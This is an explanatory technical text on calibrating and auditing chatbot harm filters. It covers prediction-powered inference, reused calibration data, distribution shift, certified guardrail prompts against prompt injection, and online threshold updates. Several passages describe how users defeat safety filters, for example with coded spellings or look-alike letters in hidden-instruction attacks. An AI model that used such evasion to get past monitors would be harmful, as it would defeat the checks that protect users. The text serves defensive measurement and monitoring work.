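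*Prediction-powered inference* combines a small set of human ratings with machine scores for many more responses. Suppose people rate 8% of 500 responses as harmful, while a model labels 12% of the same 500 and 11% of another 20,000 as harmful. The model's figure for the 500 is 4 percentage points too high, so the company subtracts 4 points from the 11% and estimates the risk at 7%. If both sets come from the same population, the model's bias cancels on average, however large it is. The estimate still depends on the human ratings, and the machine scores only correct for chance in which 500 responses people rated.

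An inaccurate model could add more noise than it removes, so the company gives the machine correction a weight, which it can estimate from the data. With n human-rated responses, N further machine-scored ones and the best weight, the variance of the estimated mean is

(σ²/n) · (1 − r²/(1 + n/N))

where σ² is the variance of the human ratings and r is their Pearson correlation with the machine scores. When N is much larger than n, the variance falls to about 1 − r² of its original value. With r = 0.55, the average correlation between Narayanan's judge and the experts, the company would need 30% fewer expert ratings for the same precision. With r = 0.04, the figure for the crowd, it would save 0.2%. The saving therefore depends on whose ratings the company wants to estimate.

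*QuEst* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to CVaR and other weighted averages of quantiles. The estimate is the CVaR of the human ratings plus a weighted correction, the CVaR of the machine scores in the large set minus their CVaR in the small one. The variance formula has the same form, but r now measures agreement in the tail. To find r for the worst tenth, the company raises every human rating below the 90% quantile to that quantile, does the same with the machine scores, and correlates the results. If harmful responses count 1 and all others 0, the manners scorer, which gives harmful responses the lowest scores, would save almost no human ratings.

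In a test on gene data, Deng and colleagues estimated the average of the top 20% of values with 100 trusted measurements and 2,000 predictions. Both the error and the width of the confidence interval fell by about half. By the formula, a reduction that large requires a tail correlation of about 0.89, higher than most correlations between language models and safety raters. They also estimated toxicity in the worst quarter of responses from each of eight language models. The method again reduced the error, and the reduction was larger where the two sets of scores agreed better. But the trusted labels in this second test came from a larger language model, not from people, so it doesn't show how many fewer human harm ratings a company would need.

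The intervals are also valid only asymptotically. If people find no harm in the small set, the machine scores get no weight, so the upper bound is zero, like the L-statistic bound.

In a filter, the scorer used to set the threshold may be a poor source of these extra scores. The filter has already blocked the responses that scored as harmful, so any harmful responses that remain are ones the scorer missed, and its scores for the remaining responses may be nearly unrelated to the human ratings. A second model that makes different mistakes would probably save more human ratings.

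## When the guarantee stops holding, and how to notice

A correctly computed threshold can be unsafe from the first day if the company also used the calibration ratings to build the filter. It can become unsafe later if the users, the language model, the scorer or the raters change.

### Ratings used twice

Suppose the company trains its scorer until it reproduces the human ratings of the same 999 answers that will be used for calibration. In the earlier example, 100 of these answers were harmful and the target was 5%. Because the scorer looks perfect on these answers, the company sets a threshold that lets 95% of them through, with a measured risk of 0.049. If the scorer has only memorised those answers and scores new ones at random, 95% of new harmful answers will also pass, and the true risk will be 0.095.

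The remedy is to fit the scorer on separate ratings. Kotte proves that a company can combine several scores in any way without losing the guarantee, as long as it learns the combination from separate data. An early version of Kotte's tests fitted and evaluated the combination on the same data. In those tests, combining scores seemed to raise ROC-AUC by 0.026, about seven times the gain on separate data.

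Repeated tuning causes the same problem. Suppose the company tests 20 versions of the chatbot's instructions on one calibration set, and each version has a true risk just above the target. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so if the results were independent, the chance of at least one passing could be as high as 64%.

Dividing δ among the 20 versions solves this only if the company wrote them all before seeing any results. Certified prompt search (CPS), the simpler method of Jawad and colleagues, works this way with a pool of 20 sets of guardrail instructions. In 4 of 12 prompt-injection set-ups, none of the 20 passed. An engineer might then look at the attacks that got through and rewrite the instructions, but another ordinary test on the same attacks would no longer be valid.

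The second method, CRISP, allows rewriting because it limits how much each test reveals about the held-out attacks. Statisticians call data protected this way a *reusable holdout*. Each round has four steps.

1. A language model rewrites the best certified instructions to let more harmless requests through, and the most promising uncertified ones to catch more attacks. It sees examples only from the training data.
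2. For each new version, CRISP computes an upper confidence bound on the missed-attack rate from the training attacks. If the bound is above the target, CRISP rejects the version without consulting the held-out attacks.
3. Otherwise, CRISP computes the same bound from the held-out attacks. If it is lower than the training bound, the check succeeds. The search finds out only that it succeeded, and uses the training bound.
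4. If the check fails, the search gets a rounded version of the held-out rate plus a margin.

Once the training data and the random choices are fixed, each new version depends only on the results of earlier checks. All the versions the search could produce therefore form a tree that is fixed before anyone consults the held-out attacks. The proof divides δ among the branches of this tree. With δ = 0.10, the first check has a failure probability of 3.7%. If every check succeeds, the second has 0.9% and the tenth 0.04%. A failed check adds a branch for every rounded value it could have released, so later checks become much stricter and the search may eventually have to stop.

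CRISP found certified instructions in all 12 set-ups. Jawad and colleagues also repeated the procedure on 50 random splits of one dataset, with a target missed-attack rate of 20%. It certified instructions on 49 splits, and all 49 met the target. The missed-attack rate averaged only 9%, so the method is cautious. CRISP also isn't always the better choice. With GPT-4o mini as the guardrail and a 10% target on this dataset, it let through 58% of harmless inputs, compared with 84% for CPS.

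### A bad scorer and a changed one

The guarantee can fail if the relation between the scorer's output and human ratings changes after calibration, even if the scorer is good. Poor accuracy that was present from the start does not invalidate the guarantee, because calibration against human ratings already accounts for the scorer's mistakes.

In the same example, a perfect scorer lets 49 of the 100 harmful answers through. Suppose users later discover a coded spelling that makes the chatbot's harmful answers get low scores. All 100 now pass, and the risk roughly doubles to 10%. A random scorer would still let about half of them through, because its scores don't depend on the spelling. If users had already been using the coded spelling before the company set the threshold, the raters would have marked those low-scoring answers as harmful, and the company would have set a lower threshold.

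*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event before and after a change, and it limits how much the change can raise the risk. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), a paper on when reasoning models should withhold an answer, shows that at a fixed threshold, the share of prompts that get a wrong answer can rise by at most this distance. If a new kind of prompt replaces 3% of the traffic, a mean risk of 0.05 can therefore rise to at most 0.08. CVaR over the worst tenth is more sensitive, and by the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula the same change can raise it by up to 0.03/0.1 = 0.30.

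### When the traffic changes

A change in users' prompts can raise or lower the risk. Kotte tested how well thresholds transfer between datasets, with a target error rate of 10% among answered inputs. The thresholds for extracting names were calibrated on news articles and tested on social media posts or Wikipedia. Those for answering questions were calibrated on trivia and tested on Google queries. The fixed thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, and in the other two the system answered almost nothing.

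These were hard cases, with model error rates between 40% and 84% on the new data. Kotte's results also suggest that shift was not the only cause. Without any shift, the corrected procedure certified none of the 121 name-extraction and question-answering set-ups at a 10% target, so a properly certified system would probably have refused everything before the transfer too. The test shows that an old threshold can do badly on new data, but it's weaker evidence about a threshold that had a valid certificate.

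Kotte also tried a rule that moves the threshold after each answer, and it missed the target in 14 of 16 cases at all seven step sizes. The printed rule moves the threshold the wrong way. The system answers when its confidence is above the threshold, so the rule should raise the threshold after too many errors, but it lowers it. The results suggest that the experiments used this version. On social media posts, the smallest model answered 99% of inputs with an error rate of 53%, whereas a rule that kept errors to 10% of all inputs would have had to refuse at least 43%. These failures therefore shouldn't count against online adjustment in general.

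Kotte's third method is a monitor with full feedback, which means it receives the error on every input, including those the system refused. For each threshold, it keeps an upper confidence bound on the average error so far, and the system answers only at thresholds where the bound is within the target. The system met the target in all 16 cases, but only because it refused every input. In easier tests without a shift, it answered between 65% and 97% of inputs and stayed within the target.

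Kotte claims that the monitor controls the error among answered inputs under any shift, and that no method can do so using errors from answered inputs alone. The proof of the second claim uses an adversary who waits for the first answer and makes it wrong. The same adversary would defeat the monitor, which also has to decide before the error is available. The monitor's bound covers the average error so far, so it can't protect against a sudden change in the next answers.

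Thresholds also failed under milder shifts. When Kotte calibrated on the earlier part of each dataset and tested on the later part, fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 set-ups. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested 16 set-ups with medical and mathematical questions, and most of the set-ups included a shift. Static methods failed in all ten runs of several set-ups, while the paper's own method, which keeps checking as data arrive, never failed. With a 5% target, the average rule of *Conformal Risk Control* had an error rate of 5.4% in one set-up and 14.6% in another.

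The usual remedy is to recalibrate on fresh ratings, and the company has to decide when those are worth collecting. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which studies the tool calls of AI agents, found that fixed thresholds fail more often as the total variation distance grows. It recommends using rescored records to estimate this distance and recalibrating before the fixed threshold exceeds its limit. This can reduce the number of ratings needed, but a check based only on scores would miss a change in how people would rate answers with the same scores.

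### When users adapt

The risk rises if users learn what gets past the filter. The guarantee covers a typical prompt from the calibration population, not a person who keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 40 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

Jawad and colleagues tested this on 30 attacks that hide instructions in a document. They made up to 100 variants of each attack, for example with odd capitals or look-alike letters, and counted the attack as successful if the guardrail allowed any variant. When two ordinary prompt optimisers wrote the guardrail's instructions, 80% of attacks succeeded within 40 variants for one optimiser and within 100 for the other. When CRISP wrote them for a 10% target, at most 7% of attacks succeeded, even with 100 variants.

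That comparison favours CRISP, because its instructions were much stricter to begin with. They missed 2% of attacks on a single attempt, compared with 33% and 37% for the optimisers, but they also blocked 42% of harmless inputs. The 7% result comes from only 30 attacks, so the true rate could be almost 20%. Jawad and colleagues say their certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts.

To certify a filter against persistent users, a company could treat a user's whole series of attempts as one case in the calibration set and record the worst rating in the series. The guarantee would then cover attackers like those in the calibration set, but not new strategies. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) handles people who change their behaviour in response to a deployed rule by recalibrating repeatedly, keeping the risk under control throughout. Its experiments predict credit defaults, so they provide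 little evidence about chatbot users, who can share a new trick overnight.

### When the model, the scorer or the raters change

Even a small change to a chatbot's instructions can invalidate its threshold. Salem and colleagues calibrated a threshold for a system that answers science questions, with a target error rate of 10%, and then changed the prompt template. The error rate was 7.8% with a more formal template, but it was 20.3% with one that asked the model to reason step by step, because the old threshold let through many answers the model was unsure about. After they recalibrated on answers from that template, the error rate fell to 6.7%.

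A scorer update can also change the risk in either direction. If the new version gives lower scores, more answers pass and the risk can only rise. If it ranks the answers differently, the company needs human ratings to tell whether the risk rose or fell.

Recalibrating for a new scorer often takes little work. If the language model and the users have stayed the same, the company can rescore the old calibration responses and compute a new threshold from the existing ratings. Companies that use Perspective can do this before Jigsaw closes it. But they also need ratings for the responses that Perspective blocked, because the new scorer may let some of them through. If the language model changes, the company needs new ratings because the new model writes different responses.

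Rating standards can also drift. If people become stricter, the risk by current standards rises, but the old ratings won't reflect it. To check for this, the company can have its current raters re-rate a random sample of the old responses. If they give higher ratings to the same text, the standard has changed, and the company should recalibrate with the new ratings. If no rating rises by more than 0.02, neither the mean nor CVaR can rise by more than 0.02. But if a new policy reclassifies a kind of answer from harmless to maximally harmful, and 1% of prompts get such an answer, CVaR over the worst tenth can rise by 0.10.

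### Moving the threshold as ratings arrive

Chen and colleagues' 2026 method adjusts the threshold after every round. In round t, people rate the candidates that pass the current threshold λ_t. The harm R_t is the worst of these ratings, or 0 after a refusal.

To control the mean, the company could lower the threshold after a harmful round and raise it after a harmless one. CVaR is harder, because whether a harm of 0.2 belongs to the worst 15% depends on all the other rounds. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula solves this problem, because for a fixed c it is an ordinary average, to which each round adds its own term. Its minimum over c is the realised CVaR, meaning the CVaR of the harms that actually occurred. The best c is the β-quantile of all the harms, which nobody knows until the end, so the method keeps a running estimate c_t. After each round, it does the following:

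1. It computes the round's cost, ℓ_t = c_t + (R_t − c_t)₊/(1 − β).
2. It updates the threshold to λ_{t+1} = λ_t − γ(ℓ_t − α), where γ is the step size.
3. It updates c to the value that would have given the lowest total cost so far, with a pull toward the middle of the rating scale that keeps the estimate stable.

Suppose β = 0.85, α = 0.10, γ = 0.05 and c_t = 0.04. After a harmless round, the loss is 0.04 and the threshold rises by 0.003. After a round with a harm of 0.34, the loss is 0.04 + 0.30/0.15 = 2.04 and the threshold falls by 0.097. It then takes about 32 harmless rounds for the threshold to return to its previous level.

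The proof adds up the threshold updates, which gives

Σ (ℓ_t − α) = (λ₁ − λ_{T+1})/γ

The average cost can therefore be far above α only if the threshold has fallen a long way. But once the threshold is below zero, the chatbot refuses everything and the harm is zero, so the costs soon fall and the threshold recovers. The updates to c keep the average cost close to the realised CVaR, which is the average cost that the best fixed c would have given. Any excess of the average cost over α and the gap between the average cost and the realised CVaR both shrink at least as fast as 1/√T, so the realised CVaR is at most α + C/√T. The constant C depends on the settings and the rating scale, but not on how the data are generated.

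The constant can be large. The table shows the limit for the settings above, calculated from the steps of the proof with a starting threshold of 0.5.

| Rounds | Highest realised CVaR the proof allows |
|---|---|
| 300 | No limit |
| 1,000 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 |
| 100,000 | 0.13 |

The method did much better than this in the toxicity experiment. Chen and colleagues used Llama 3.2-3B with a target CVaR of 0.10, mostly reporting results for the worst 15% of rounds. Detoxify and a retrained version of it again supplied the "human" ratings and the machine scores. They tested three sampling regimes. The mix of responses stayed the same in the uniform regime, while sampling gradually favoured responses with higher machine scores in the adversarial regime. The third regime added sudden jumps up and down. The realised CVaR settled near 0.10 in all three, though it fluctuated more in the two changing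 regimes, where the threshold fell substantially over time.

The static L-statistic threshold was safe but too cautious in all three regimes, so the adaptive method's advantage was blocking less. The experiment was also an easy test for a static filter, because the shift favoured responses with high machine scores, which a fixed threshold blocks, and left the relation between machine scores and "human" ratings unchanged. A coded spelling that lowers the machine scores of harmful answers would have been a harder test. The paper's finance experiment better shows the danger of a fixed setting. Between 1991 and 2025, a fixed split between stocks and bonds had sharply higher tail losses in the 2008 crisis and after the pandemic began, while the adaptive split kept them near the target.

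Online control requires human ratings throughout deployment. Both updates use R_t, so people have to rate the passing candidates in each round before the next one begins. Schirmer and colleagues note that safety labels are usually unavailable during live monitoring. Because the theorem doesn't require harm to rise with the threshold, the company can reduce the work by defining R_t as the rating of the one answer it shows and having people rate only that. It could also treat a random sample of conversations as the rounds, but the theorem would then cover only the sample.

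In the example, the proof sets no limit for roughly the first 300 rounds, and Chen and colleagues discard the first 100 rounds of each experiment. A company could start from a threshold calibrated in the ordinary way, which would be safer if the population hadn't changed yet. Even in later rounds, the guarantee applies to the record as a whole, not to the latest week. After a long quiet period the threshold may be close to 1, and a new kind of attack can then succeed several times before the threshold falls far enough to stop it.

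### An audit checklist

A company that keeps a fixed threshold can check it regularly, for example every month.

1. Collect fresh human ratings. Draw a random sample of recent prompts, including those the chatbot refused, and have people rate the responses as they did for calibration. User complaints are not a substitute, because people who get a harmful answer they wanted won't complain.

2. Compute a confidence bound on the current risk. Suppose the target is 5%, ratings are yes-or-no, and the sample has 500 prompts. If at most 16 of them have a harmful answer, the company can be 95% confident that the risk is still within the target. If 34 or more do, there is strong evidence that it isn't. Anything in between is inconclusive, and the company should collect more ratings or lower the threshold in the meantime. For 95% confidence in twelve monthly audits together, it should divide the 5%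 failure probability by twelve or use a bound that stays valid under repeated checks.

3. Track the refusal rate, which needs no ratings and can therefore be checked every day. A rise may mean more provocations or a stricter scorer. A fall can be more worrying. In the coded-spelling example, refusals would drop from 5% to zero as the risk doubled. A stable rate doesn't show that the filter is safe, because harmful answers may have replaced harmless ones with the same scores.

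4. Keep version records for the language model and its instructions, the sampling settings, the scorer, the rating guidelines and the rater pool. Also record every use of the calibration ratings. The API reference OpenAI's *Moderations* lists both "omni-moderation-latest" and a dated version, and the dated one is the safer choice for a calibrated filter. The company should also rescore a fixed set of responses every day, because any change beyond the scorer's normal variation would reveal an unannounced update.
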